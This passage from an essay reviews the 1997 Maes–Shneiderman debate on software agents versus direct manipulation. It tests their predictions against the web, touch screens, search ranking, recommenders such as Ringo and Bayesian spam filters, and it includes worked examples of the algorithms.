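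The Anti-Mac was also a thought experiment. Its inventors never built a prototype and admitted that the design was mostly impractical with the computers of the time. Nielsen had been similarly cautious in a 1993 paper on interfaces that would infer what users wanted, writing that a full system was unlikely within ten years. It would be unfair to fault either paper because the interface it described did not exist by 2007.

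### What Maes and Shneiderman still disagreed about

An audience member at IUI 97 asked whether the debate would end in "some kind of 'Shneider-Maes'". Shneiderman and Maes already agreed on several points. Both wanted a good visible interface, whether or not it had an agent behind it, and both wanted users to be able to see what the program had recorded about them. By then neither was defending animated characters, and both doubted that speech would be generally useful. Maes even imagined a version of FilmFinder in which an agent would learn the user's tastes and highlight parts of the display.

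They still disagreed about how much visible controls could do. Maes saw "real limits" to visualization and direct manipulation as computing became more complex. Shneiderman thought direct manipulation was a young idea with plenty of room to develop. When someone complained about long searches through menus, he recommended "fast and vast menus".

Shneiderman and Maes also disagreed about what users want. Shneiderman believed people want to feel they did the job themselves, while Maes believed they often just want someone else to do it. Both are surely right about some tasks, so the important question is how many tasks fit each view. How much wrong guesses matter also depends on the task. Maes thought an agent could be very useful even if it sometimes suggested a dull web page, while Shneiderman's warning about distrust covered everyday software as well as cockpits.

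Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less about responsibility than he made it sound. Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents, but she did not see why this was more of a problem for agents than for other software. Shneiderman objected to the language used for agents, which he thought encouraged people to hold the computer responsible. Maes had been more concerned in 1995, when she told *Wired* that people would question who was responsible if, for example, an agent bought something its owner did not want.

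Maes and Shneiderman disagreed most deeply about using human helpers as a model. Maes's argument began with students, assistants and mechanics. Shneiderman said that people are not machines, and that human-to-human interaction is not a good model for designing interfaces. If he was right, the fact that busy managers delegate shows that they need help, but not that a program should help them the way an assistant does.

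Shneiderman also complained that agent researchers neglected the interface. He said the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the supervision of agents as a topic. Maes answered that the field was maturing and had learned "the hard way" to pay attention to understanding and control.

### Maes in 2025

By 2025 Maes was making a similar complaint herself. In the *Wired* article *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Rogers found her as optimistic as ever about personal automation. But she thought that "extremely naive" engineers were spending too little time on how people and computers interact, and that their recklessness could cause another AI winter, a period when interest and funding collapse. Current agents, she said, were "not at all optimized for human-design issues". They were still easy to trick, and users trusted their answers when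 they shouldn't.

She was also more worried about what people lose when they delegate. In an interview published by Masters of Scale, she said that students who delegate their thinking and homework to AI "don't really learn anything". In 1997 she had not minded staying ignorant about cars, because she wanted to learn other things. But a student who delegates an essay misses what the assignment was meant to teach, even if the essay is good. Her group has been experimenting with tutors that ask students questions instead of giving them answers.

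She described her agents of the 1990s as "a little bit too early", and said her team had foreseen one problem with recommendation systems. They had advised designers to include items outside a person's usual tastes to encourage them to explore. But companies that depend on advertising have an incentive to show whatever people will click on. She called this a hard lesson about good intentions in research, and said AI companies were again treating the human impact of their technology as an afterthought.

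## Whether visible interfaces would give way

Maes predicted that direct manipulation would have to give way to delegation for untrained people. Billions of them have started using networked computers since 1997, so the prediction has had a fair test.

### The web and the touch screen

In 1997 about 2% of the world's population used the internet, according to Our World in Data (2025), which is roughly 120 million people. Our World in Data's *The Internet’s history has just begun* gives 413 million users for 2000 and more than a billion from 2005. For 2022, ITU's *Two-thirds of the world’s population uses the Internet* (2022) put the figure at 5.3 billion, or 66% of the population. (ITU is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Such estimates are rough, and Our World in Data's *Internet* has only 63% for 2023.)

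Nearly all of these people operated the web by hand, clicking on links, filling in forms and pressing the Back button when they went wrong. A link is a visible object that the user points at, and following it is easy to reverse, so browsing meets most of Shneiderman's principles. The announcement of his 2026 debate with Maes credits him with the highlighted textual link, which became part of Hyperties, a precursor to the web.

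Touch screens were even closer to what he had described, because the user's finger is on the object itself. Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and opened its App Store in July 2008. People downloaded 10 million apps in the first weekend, when about 800 were available, according to Apple's *iPhone App Store Downloads Top 10 Million in First Weekend* (2008). Two months later, Apple's *App Store Downloads Top 100 Million Worldwide* (2008) reported more than 3,000 apps. By 2018 there were 2 million, according to AppleInsider's *Apple details history of App Store on its 10th anniversary* (2018).

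Most Americans already had a mobile phone when they switched to a smartphone. In May 2011, 83% of adults owned a cellphone, according to Pew Research Center's *Mobile phone ownership*. Only 35% had a smartphone that year, and 68% did by 2015, according to another Pew survey reported in Digital Trends' *Smartphone usage soars in US as other devices’ popularity declines*. The share was 85% in 2021, according to 9to5Mac.

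Touch interfaces break one of Shneiderman's rules, because many of their actions are invisible. Someone who has never seen a person delete a message by swiping it sideways may not discover the gesture. But Shneiderman correctly forecast that direct manipulation was more likely than agents to influence advanced interfaces. Nielsen, who had predicted in 1993 that interfaces without commands would reach everybody from 1996, concedes this. He writes that the web and the touch screen arrived instead, with "27 more years of pointing at things".

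Maes's condition was that people use these interfaces effectively, and adoption figures don't show whether they did. In an OECD survey of adults in 33 countries, published in 2016, only about one person in twenty reached the highest level at solving problems with a computer. Many of the others could send an e-mail or buy a ticket but would have struggled with a task that took several steps in more than one program. Maes could fairly say that these people needed help, but they got it more often from relatives and colleagues than from agents.

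Maes was also right that designers could not cope with growing complexity by adding more sliders and buttons. On phones, they mostly divided the work among many small apps instead, each with a few controls, which neither speaker had suggested in the debate. She correctly predicted that the desktop metaphor would not fit a networked world. Web users dealt with pages and links, and phones later did without overlapping windows and mostly hid the folders. But another visible interface replaced the desktop. Phone apps also took much everyday software out of the browser, which Maes had expected to become the only interface.

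### Search engines and filters

The web was hard to use in 1997, when the National Research Council's *More Than Screen Deep* described a prospective student looking for scholarships in a well-known index of websites. The student opened "Education" and searched for "Scholarship Information", which produced two entries, one under organisations for mathematics. More buttons or a bigger picture of the index would not have helped this student much.

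Ranking solved much of the problem. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, then students at Stanford, described how their search engine, Google, used links to estimate a page's importance. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. A page with a score of 6 and three links passes on 2 points through each, which the formula then reduces by a fixed proportion, usually 15%. Because each score depends on other scores, the program repeats the calculation until the scores barely change. A page scores highly if many pages link to it, or if a few important ones do. Google combined this score with how well the query matched the words on the page and in the links to it.

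Maes thought the web was too unstructured to visualize, and she was right that no map of it would become a common way to navigate it. But its links were a kind of structure, which millions of people had created by hand while making their own pages.

A search engine of this kind had none of Maes's four properties. It gave everyone the same results for the same words, it waited for a query, and its crawler ran day and night but not for any particular user. Google later began to adjust results to people's past searches, which made it partly personal and adaptive. Search doesn't fit direct manipulation well either, since the user types words instead of acting on a visible object. But it does have the quick, reversible steps Shneiderman wanted, because a user who gets poor results can change a word and try again.

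Search supports Maes's view in one important way. A person who reads the first ten results out of several million has delegated the choice of those ten to a program, and few users could explain how it selects them. This delegation was necessary. Search also supports the view of Shneiderman, who had allowed for clever algorithms underneath a predictable interface, because the search box always worked the same way even though nobody could predict what it would find.

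Shopping and travel sites took more from Shneiderman. Someone booking a flight can set a maximum price, exclude flights with two stops and drag a slider to remove early departures, much as FilmFinder's users removed long films. These filters did not come only from dynamic queries, since librarians had long classified books by several independent attributes. For years, the filters also lacked FilmFinder's best feature, which was that users could watch the results change as they moved a slider. The website had to send a new page after each choice. A ranking program usually still sorted the flights or shoes that remained.

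Maes's prediction that direct manipulation would have to give way to "some form of delegation" failed. Visible controls spread to more people than ever, with a ranking program behind some of them. This combination resembles the 1997 advice of a National Academies steering committee, which recommended keeping visual interfaces and adding speech, gesture and agents to them. It is also what Maes meant when she called direct manipulation and agents complementary. Ranking could count as a form of delegation, but people delegated only the sorting and went on doing the rest of the task themselves.

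### Information visualization after FilmFinder

Christopher Ahlberg turned FilmFinder into a commercial product called Spotfire, and by the time of the debate people could download a demonstration version. Users could choose what each axis showed and what the size and colour of a dot meant. In one display of films, larger dots stood for award winners. Spotfire's customers were people who analyse data for a living, and the software company TIBCO bought it in 2007 for $195 million. In 2019 Salesforce paid $15.7 billion for Tableau, a later program for making interactive charts.

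These programs made the dashboard, a screen of charts that summarises how an organisation is doing, an ordinary part of office work. Outside the office, the most successful visualization is probably the online map. People drag it, zoom in and tap a restaurant to see its opening hours. This follows the sequence Shneiderman recommended in his closing slide: overview first, then zoom and filter, then details on demand.

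Dashboards and online maps don't usually show thousands of separate items. A typical dashboard summarizes its records as a few totals and averages. The juvenile justice department would have seen the average number of days until a decision instead of the separate yellow lines that led Shneiderman's team to the drug busts. Online maps hide most restaurants until the user zooms in. Web search also kept its plain list of text, although Shneiderman had said his field was moving toward presenting search results visually.

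An audience member at IUI 97 had suggested a reason. He said that searching takes longer when there is more to look through, and that older people with a small useful field of view may miss what is at the edges. He gave the example of a new cashier looking for the hamburger key. Trained analysts can learn to read a screen with 4,000 dots, but most people looking for a film have no reason to, and phones later made the screen smaller.

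Most designers ignored Shneiderman's advice to show 4,000 items. Interfaces did move towards information visualization, as forecast, but in the form of maps for the general public and charts for people at work.

### Speech

Speech recognition was poor in 1997. Shneiderman said it wasn't catching on even for minor tasks such as voice dialling, and Maes had avoided it because the systems often didn't understand her accent.

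As speech recognition improved, it became possible to test their shared view that speech would mainly suit people whose hands were busy. Apple added the voice assistant Siri to the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon introduced Alexa with its Echo loudspeaker in 2014. For *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019), Ammari and colleagues interviewed 19 users of voice assistants and analysed almost 260,000 commands from 82 Alexa devices and 88 Google Home devices. People mostly used the assistants to play music, look things up and control household equipment such as lights.

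This niche is larger than either speaker described, because someone on a sofa asking for a song usually has both hands free. But the requests are short, and the user can easily tell whether the assistant got them right. Few people would choose to compare ten flights by hearing them read out one after another. Shneiderman had said that speech output is slow and interrupts thinking, and neither problem depends on how well the machine recognises words.

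His forecast that speech would not become a generally usable tool therefore proved correct, at least for the assistants of the 2010s. They are a weaker test of his theory that speaking uses the memory people need for thinking, because Siri and Alexa could not do much complicated work however people addressed them, so users had little reason to try. Newer assistants that combine speech with a large language model are a better test. Some of them let the user interrupt, according to Nielsen, though in most conversations the user and the assistant still take strict turns.

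### Typed language after 2022

The natural-language products that Shneiderman dismissed in 1997, such as Lotus HAL, accepted only the kinds of sentence their designers had planned for. Users could not see where those limits were, whereas a menu at least shows what is available.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, accepted almost any sentence and usually gave a relevant answer. In September 2026, OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people in the world. Clearly, many of them now type requests for work they used to do with visible controls, such as writing a spreadsheet formula or comparing several web pages. The user count doesn't show how much they have stopped doing in other software.

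Nielsen says it took so long because he and others had expected the wrong solution. They thought computers could handle meaning only if people first labelled documents with standard attributes such as author, topic and importance. Language models instead learned from huge amounts of unlabelled text. He now calls the old assumption a "schema fallacy" and admits that neither of his papers from the 1990s mentioned machine learning.

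Shneiderman implied that natural language would keep failing, which was true for 25 years but no longer is. Maes's version is harder to judge. She said that most agents had no natural-language interface, and this is still true of recommenders, the most widespread software with several of her four properties. A chatbot that only answers questions is not proactive, so it hardly counts as an agent in her sense. Language-model agents that carry out tasks are clearly an exception, but her general statement proved correct.

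People who can choose between typing and pointing may still mostly point. Parker Ziegler and colleagues tested this with an editor that had a prompt box next to ordinary click-and-drag controls. According to Pipeline Mag's summary of the study, *The Prompt Box Lost 94% of the Time to the Ordinary Mouse* (2026), participants used the prompt for only 6% of their edits. They typed when they wanted to change many things at once, or when they assumed the controls could not do what they wanted. One near-novice who was stuck on a mapping exercise still did not use the prompt box, unsure whether a request "had to be in technical terms".

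This supports Shneiderman, but one experiment with one kind of editor can't settle much. Maps and drawings suit the mouse because dragging a shape is easier than describing where it should go. Counting edits may also understate the prompt's usefulness if a single request can replace dozens of drags. The same article, which Pipeline Mag labels as AI-generated, mentions conflicting data from the analytics company Amplitude. It also cites the growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which has no visual workspace for the user to manipulate.

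The near-novice's difficulty is probably common. Nielsen estimates that about half of adults in rich countries have low literacy and struggle to describe in writing what they want. He thinks language is best for large changes, such as making a whole design calmer, and pointing is best for correcting a particular paragraph or face. Ziegler's participants seem to have divided the work between the two in much the same way without anyone telling them to.

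### Human-like characters

Microsoft Bob had already failed when Shneiderman predicted that human-like interfaces had no future. Microsoft's next attempt, the Office Assistant, also became unpopular. Maes's 1995 prediction of agents that look alive on the screen did not come true either.

But a computer does not need a face to seem like a person. At IUI 97 an audience member cited research at Stanford showing that people cannot help treating a talking computer as human, and predicted that Shneiderman would simply advise against speech. Johnson and Roberts had argued in *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star office computer, that direct manipulation encourages people to think of a computer as a tool, while natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant or coworker. They were curious which the users would prefer.

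Today's chatbots have names, call themselves "I" and have a consistent manner, but usually no face. They have kept a mass market, so Shneiderman's forecast failed, although he was right about cartoons. It is less clear that people use chatbots *because* of the personality. They may put up with it, or not mind it, because the answers are useful. Comparing use of these chatbots with use of one that gave equally good answers in the neutral style of an encyclopedia would help show which explanation is right.

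### What would show that people are giving up visible controls

So far, chatbots have added to the number of visible controls. Birman, an interface designer, complains in *Interfaces in the Age of AI* that ChatGPT now has several modes, assorted sidebars, libraries and "a pile of switches". Birman expects people to go on doing some things by hand because they enjoy it, just as people with servants always chose which tasks to do themselves. That may be true of editing photographs, but it is less likely to be true of renewing car insurance.

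Others expect a much faster change. The research company Gartner forecast in August 2025 that a third of user experiences would move from conventional apps to agents by 2028, according to *エージェント時代の体験設計*, an article on the Japanese blog of the consultancy Cognizant. The forecast seems hard to check, because "user experiences" can't be counted.

A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *当AI开始替你行动，界面开始不再像界面* (2026) ("When AI starts acting for you, the interface stops looking like an interface"), is more specific. It describes a home screen without app icons or a list of e-mails, which would show what the agents are working on, what has changed since yesterday and what the user needs to decide. For a business trip, the user might tell an agent to follow past preferences and ask only if the cost exceeds 3,000 yuan or there is some risk. The commentary's claim that computers are separating action from the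 interface for the first time overlooks Kasbah, the haggling program from Maes's lab. The screen would still be a visible interface, with buttons for approving and stopping things, but people would use it to supervise work instead of doing it themselves.

Falling use of apps and websites would therefore be useful evidence, but only if it fell because people were delegating tasks they used to do by hand. Expanded Ramblings (2026), a site that collects statistics, cites an estimate by the research company Sensor Tower that people spent 4.2 trillion hours in apps in 2024, or about two hours a day for each mobile phone user in the world. Much of this time goes to watching videos and reading feeds, and it could fall because parents impose limits or people get bored. Visits to websites can also fall because a search engine answers the question on its own page.

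Bookings, payments and insurance renewals would be better to count. If their number held steady while far fewer people opened the relevant apps and websites, and agents handled the rest, visible controls would be giving way in the sense that Maes meant. The evidence would be stronger if the old controls were still available and worked well, because people would then be choosing to delegate. If a company had removed its booking form, the figures could look the same without showing what its customers wanted.

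## Agents absorbed into recommenders and spam filters

People went on pointing and clicking while software that learned about them spread in the background. Shneiderman and Maes had nearly agreed on this in 1997. He gave her "half a point" for hidden adaptation, and she said that the most successful agents were almost invisible. Firefly, whose website never used the word "agents", suited both as an example. In his summing-up, as the two record it, Shneiderman suggested that agents might mature this way, working "below the table" with a direct manipulation interface on top.

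### Maes's mail agent

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described a "mail clerk" that learned by storing cases. Whenever its owner filed, deleted or answered a message, the program recorded the action along with details of the message, such as the sender, the other recipients and the words in the subject line. When a new message arrived, it found the most similar old ones (five, for example) and predicted that the owner would do the same again, without turning the cases into general rules.

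To measure similarity, the program gave more weight to features that had predicted the owner's actions well. If the owner put everything from one sender in the same folder, the sender's name got a high weight. Each old message then counted towards the action the owner had taken on it, with a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the new message. Suppose the owner had filed three of the five nearest messages, at distances of 1, 2 and 2, and deleted the other two, both at a distance of 4. Filing scores 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 and deleting scores ¼ + ¼ = ½, so the program predicts filing.

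It also calculated how confident it should be:

confidence = [1 − (d₁ ÷ n₁) ÷ (d₂ ÷ n₂)] × (n ÷ N)

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest message with the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of nearby messages with that action. d₂ and n₂ are the same measures for messages with any other action. The last part is the share of the N messages that are close enough to be useful. In the example, d₁ ÷ n₁ is 1/3, d₂ ÷ n₂ is 2, and if all five messages are close enough, the confidence is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

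The owner set two thresholds. The program suggested an action if its confidence was above the "tell-me" threshold. If its confidence was also above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and added the action to a report the owner could read at any time. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the program would only suggest filing this message, but if the owner lowered the second to 0.8, the program would file it. Each action had its own thresholds, so a cautious owner could require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse. The program could justify a choice by showing the old messages it was based on. The owner could also teach it directly by making up a message with only a sender's name and dragging it into a folder.

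Few mail programs since have given people this much control over what the software learns. But Maes and Kozierok had tested the mail agent only on simulated users when they published the design. Seven calendar agents of the same type had learned to make mostly correct predictions, and they had low confidence in nearly all the wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok expected real people, who are less consistent, to slow the learning. The agent also had a small cartoon face in the corner of the screen that looked surprised when the user rejected a suggestion.

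The forecast that Elon University quotes from Maes failed, because the mail agent had not become a product by the end of 1997. The nearest equivalent reached a mass market in 2010, when Google added Priority Inbox to Gmail. Priority Inbox learned from which messages people opened and answered, and put the mail it predicted would matter at the top. It combined a model for all users with adjustments for each person. Google's engineers reported that employees who used it spent 6% less time reading mail. The saving was small and the company measured it on its own staff, but the learning agents of the 1990s had lacked this kind of evidence. The predicted function therefore arrived in another form, without thresholds set by the owner or the power to file and delete mail.

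### How Ringo predicted a rating

Firefly developed from Ringo, a music recommender that most people used by e-mail. According to *Social Information Filtering* (Shardanand and Maes, 1995), Ringo sent each new user a list of 125 artists to rate from 1 ("Pass the earplugs") to 7 ("One of my FAVORITE few!"). It looked for people whose ratings were similar to the user's and predicted that the user would like what they liked, without any information about how the music sounded.

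Shardanand and Maes tried several ways to measure similarity. The one they preferred compares each rating with 4, the neutral middle of the scale:

similarity = Σ(a − 4)(b − 4) ÷ √[Σ(a − 4)² × Σ(b − 4)²]

The letters a and b stand for two people's ratings of the same item, and Σ means adding up over all the items that both have rated. The result is 1 for identical tastes and −1 for opposite ones. Ringo ignored everyone below a chosen threshold and took a weighted average of the rest:

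predicted rating = Σ(similarity × rating) ÷ Σ(similarity)

In this small example, Ana has not heard the fourth record.

| | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Record 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 2 | ? |
| Carl | 6 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Dee | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Carl's first three ratings are the same as Ana's, so his similarity to her is 1. Ana's ratings differ from 4 by 2, 1 and −2, and Dee's by 3, 0 and 0. Multiplying these differences in pairs and adding the products gives 6. Each person's squared differences add up to 9, so the denominator is √(9 × 9) = 9, and Dee's similarity to Ana is 6 ÷ 9, or about 0.67. With a threshold of 0.6, both Carl's and Dee's ratings count. The prediction is (1 × 7 + 0.67 × 2) ÷ (1 + 0.67), which is 5, or "Good Stuff". A plain average of their ratings would be 4.5.

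The prediction can change for reasons Ana cannot see. If Dee had given Record 1 a rating of 1 instead of 7, her similarity to Ana would be −0.67. Ringo would drop her and predict a 7 for Ana, even though Ana's own ratings had not changed.

To test the method, Shardanand and Maes took 1,000 users' profiles, hid a fifth of the ratings and predicted them from the rest. Using each artist's average rating gave a mean error of 1.3 points on a seven-point scale. The preferred method, with a threshold of 0.6, modestly reduced the error to 1.1 and could predict 91% of the hidden ratings. The improvement was much larger for artists that people loved or hated, who are the ones people most want to know about. For them, the error fell from 1.8 to 1.2.

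Many users were disappointed at first, but the results improved once they rated the bad suggestions too, because Ringo then matched them with different people. This is an ordinary way to correct a program, since the profile consisted of information the user had entered and could add to. Ringo also gave a confidence level with each recommendation.

### Who invented collaborative filtering

The host of a Masters of Scale interview credited Maes and her team with inventing collaborative filtering. Her biography on the same page says, more accurately, that she "helped invent" it. Researchers at Xerox's research centre had already used the term in 1992 to describe their Tapestry system. Tapestry's users could ask for documents that particular people had approved, but they had to know whose taste they shared. Ringo found people with similar taste automatically.

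GroupLens did the same independently. *GroupLens* (1994), by Paul Resnick and colleagues, described a system for Usenet, a large collection of online discussion groups. Readers rated articles, and the system predicted other readers' scores by assuming that people who had agreed before would probably agree again. Shardanand and Maes acknowledged learning of similar projects while building Ringo, including film recommenders at Bellcore, a telephone research company, and at an institute in Berkeley. They also reported that their methods beat the GroupLens method, though the comparison used Ringo's data.

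Ringo opened to the public in July 1994 and had 2,100 users by September. MIT News reported in 1995 that Maes's group also had HOMR, Ringo's successor, and Webhound, a similar service for web pages. Firefly, the clearest commercial successor to the lab's work, turned the method into a business. Microsoft bought the company in 1998, a sale mentioned in Maes's biography in the announcement of her 2026 debate with Shneiderman. Microsoft used Firefly's technology for Passport, a service for logging in to websites, and closed the Firefly site in 1999.

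Members of the GroupLens team founded Net Perceptions in 1996, and Amazon was an early customer. Amazon then developed its own recommendation method, which Greg Linden and two colleagues described in 2003. It compares products by how often the same customers buy both, rather than looking for similar customers. Amazon works out a table of similar products in advance, so it can respond quickly when someone opens a page, even with tens of millions of customers.

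Ringo's developers had tested a related idea, suggested by Karl Sims, that predicted a user's rating of an artist from their ratings of similar artists. It was sometimes slightly more accurate than their preferred method but could make fewer predictions. Amazon's method resembles it, but that doesn't show that Amazon copied it. Netflix also built its own recommender, Cinematch, in 2000. Maes deserves credit for expecting such software to spread, but not for all the later programs.

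### How spam filters learned

People cannot use sliders to solve the problem of unwanted mail, and sorting it by hand is the work they want to avoid. According to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), early filters looked for words such as "Viagra", and spammers responded by writing "V1agra". Fixed rules also suit some people badly. For example, a journalist may need press releases, which look much like spam.

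Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, trained a filter on messages that people had already sorted. For each word, it calculated how often the word appeared in junk and how often in legitimate mail. It combined these figures with Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

P(junk | words) = P(junk) × P(word 1 | junk) × P(word 2 | junk) ÷ P(words)

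The vertical bar means "given", so P(word 1 | junk) is the share of junk messages that contain the first word. The method is called naive Bayes because it multiplies the shares as if each word appeared independently of the others, which is usually false. Someone who writes "free" in an advertisement is more likely to write "money" as well.

Suppose 20% of a person's mail is junk. The word "free" appears in 40% of junk and 5% of legitimate mail, and "money" appears in 30% of junk and 1% of legitimate mail. For a message with both words, the figure for junk is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.024, and the figure for legitimate mail is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0004. Dividing 0.024 by the sum of the two figures gives a probability of about 98.4% that the message is junk.

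The filter would still deliver it, because Sahami and colleagues set the threshold at 99.9%. This amounts to treating the loss of one legitimate message as about 999 times as bad as letting one junk message through. More evidence could tip the balance. If the subject line was also full of dollar signs, and this was 20 times as common in junk, the probability would rise to just over 99.9% and the filter would remove the message. (The real filter selected 500 features and also took account of words that were missing.)

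The threshold does the same job as "do-it" in Maes's mail agent, but here the researchers chose it for the user.

Maes had said that successful agents relied on machine learning or user programming. The spam filter mostly supports her, though some hand-coded knowledge helped. Using words alone, the filter caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of the messages it marked as junk were junk. Sahami and colleagues then added about 35 phrases, such as "be over 21", and some 20 other clues, such as whether the message came from a university address. Most of those 20 clues came from a short brainstorming meeting. With the additions, the filter caught 98.3% of the junk, and 100% of the messages it marked as junk were junk.

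That test was too easy, because people had already deleted many of the legitimate messages they didn't want to keep. Sahami and colleagues therefore tried the filter on everything one user received in a week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly marked 3 of 177 legitimate ones as junk. One of the three was spam that somebody had forwarded, and the other two were news stories about "hype" among search engine companies. The researchers did not think the user would have missed anything important. They were probably right about those three messages, but one person's mail for one week is too small a sample to show how often a filter would lose an important message.

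The idea reached many more programmers in August 2002, when Paul Graham published the essay "A Plan for Spam". Graham had worked out his method without knowing about the earlier research, and later wrote that readers had told him about it. Mozilla soon added basic junk-mail classification to its free e-mail program. These filters did one of the jobs Maes had wanted a mail agent to do, although the people who built them did not need her agent as a starting point.

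### Reach and accuracy since then

Google launched Gmail in 2004 and let its users report spam with one click. The filter learned from many users, as Ringo had, so one person's report could help protect others. In 2015 Google said that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam, and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. By comparison, about 5% of the messages that the filter in the 1998 test let through were junk, and it misfiled 1.7% of legitimate messages.

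In 2023 Google said that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and stopped nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. Outsiders can't easily check these figures. The amount of wanted mail lost is also hard to measure, since people rarely report a message they never knew about. Still, e-mail would be close to unusable if even a small share of those 15 billion messages arrived every day.

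The accuracy of recommenders turned out to be difficult to improve. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. The winning team took almost three years to reduce the typical error, on a scale of one to five stars, from about 0.95 to 0.86. (The measure is the square root of the average squared error, which gives more weight to large mistakes.) Netflix never put the complete winning system into service, because its engineers did not think the extra accuracy was worth the effort.

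Shneiderman's forecast that collaborative filtering would become important in many domains came true well before 2007. By then, shoppers were already used to it for books, music and films. Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt of Netflix wrote in 2015 that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours people streamed, with search accounting for the rest. Netflix had more than 300 million paid memberships at the end of 2024.

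However, "influenced" may overstate the effect of recommendations when they fill nearly the whole screen. In 2015, Amit Sharma, Jake Hofman and Duncan Watts estimated how many clicks Amazon's recommendations caused. They looked for products whose popularity had suddenly jumped, perhaps because of a television appearance, and checked how many of the additional visitors went on to the recommended products. They concluded that at least 75% of the clicks on recommendations would probably have happened anyway. For example, someone who buys a winter hat may already intend to buy gloves. So recommendations may often save people a search rather than show them something they would never have found, which is useful but less than Maes had hoped for.

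### What users can inspect and reverse

When a spam filter wrongly flags a legitimate message, the user can open the spam folder and move the message back. In a patent application filed in June 1998, Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues at Microsoft described this design and two others, which were to mark suspected spam visibly or to discard it. All three designs could use the same estimate of the probability that a message was spam, but a user could not recover a legitimate message that the filter had discarded.

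The spam folder only partly protects people from losing legitimate mail. Mail services reject many messages before they reach any folder, Gmail deletes messages in the spam folder after 30 days, and people have to remember to look there. But those who expect an important message know where to check, which is a big advantage over a program whose mistakes they can't see.

GroupLens also showed users its predictions. It displayed a predicted score for articles in the news reader, so someone could ignore a low score and read the article anyway. A ranked feed, such as a social network's home page, uses predictions to decide which posts appear. It may choose a few dozen from thousands, and users have no folder where they can find the others.

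| Program | What the user can inspect | How the user can correct it | What the user cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maes's mail agent | A report of its actions and the old messages behind them | Change a threshold, reject an action or give an example | Little of importance |
| Ringo | The user's own ratings and the confidence of each prediction | Rate more artists | Who the similar users are |
| Spam filter with a folder | The suspected messages | Move a message back | Mail that the service refused outright |
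| Ranked feed | The items near the top | Hide an item or ask for less like it | The items that it left out |

The source of the profile changed too. In Ringo, people said what they liked. Netflix replaced its stars with a thumbs up or down in 2017, and explained that what people watched had become more important than how they rated it. This saves the user work, and it may predict viewing better, since people give high ratings to serious documentaries that they never finish. It also makes a mistaken profile harder to correct. A person can change a rating, but can't easily take back an evening spent watching bad television because a guest chose it. (Companies have since added ways to delete viewing history or ask for different suggestions. Whether these controls work, and what the companies want the recommendations to achieve, are matters for the discussion of whose interests an agent serves.)

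Maes had wanted recommenders to help people understand themselves a little. In the Masters of Scale interview, she said her team had recommended telling users how rare their taste was. A feed with that feature would still leave things out, but it would give users some idea of how narrow their selection was.

### Maes's function and Shneiderman's form

Spam filters are better evidence for Maes than recommenders are because they meet the stricter test of delegation, in which software carries out the task instead of offering a suggestion. They did so for a mass market by 2007, long before language-model agents. A spam filter starts work without a command, runs for years and changes as the mail changes, though it is less personal than the agent she described, since it learns largely from other people. According to Elon University, Maes said in 1995 that better interfaces would not be enough to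 cope with the complexity of the online world. She was right about junk mail. As with the car engine in her example, hardly anyone would want to do the sorting themselves, even with perfect controls.

Recommenders have all four of her properties when they run continuously, learn from one person's behaviour and show new suggestions without being asked. They support only the weaker form of her prediction, because the customer still chooses the film. Recommenders and spam filters both confirmed her view that successful agents would be nearly invisible.

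Her claim that agents succeed only if users understand them and never feel out of control held up much worse. Hundreds of millions of people use feeds whose workings they could not explain. A company can therefore do very well with a recommender its users don't understand, though understanding might still make the recommender better for them.

Shneiderman was wrong to think that occasional bad guesses would quickly drive people away, at least from this kind of software. Some laboratory evidence supports his view. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when it forecast better than they did. But those participants earned bonuses for accuracy, so relying on a bad forecast could cost them money, whereas someone who gets a dull film recommendation can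 ignore it in a second. Maes expected agents to be useful where errors did little harm, which explains the difference well.

How much harm a spam filter's mistake does also depends on the filter's design. A filter that moves a job offer to a folder does less harm than one that deletes it, because the user can still retrieve it. Spam filtering is the clearest case in which both Maes and Shneiderman were right, because Shneiderman's principle of reversible actions made Maes's kind of software safe enough to use every day.

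Shneiderman's case is weaker for recommenders. Designers kept his visible pictures, familiar buttons and quick way back, but not the predictability he wanted from them. People open a feed because they expect it to differ from yesterday's. Hidden adaptation met his standard if predictability means knowing what a button does. But if it means foreseeing what will appear, people accepted its loss, and his "half a point" should have been a whole one.

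## Software that acts without being asked

People can ignore most of what spam filters and recommenders do on their own, but software that interrupts them is harder to ignore. Maes expected users to welcome software that offered help before they asked, while Shneiderman expected them to prefer software they could predict. According to the press release for CHI 97, his side's reason was that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. The first big test had already begun in January 1997, the month of the IUI debate, when Microsoft released Office 97 with an animated paper clip that offered help unasked.

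### Lumiere and the experts in the next room

The default character of the Office Assistant was a paper clip officially named Clippit but usually called Clippy. The Assistant grew partly out of Lumiere, a Microsoft research project that began in 1993 and aimed to work out what people were trying to do from what they did on the screen. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how the researchers first checked whether human experts could do this. People with varying experience of Excel worked through some spreadsheet tasks, believing that an experimental help system was watching and would occasionally guess how to help. In fact, experts in another room typed the advice, which appeared on a second monitor. They could see the user's screen but did not know what the tasks were.

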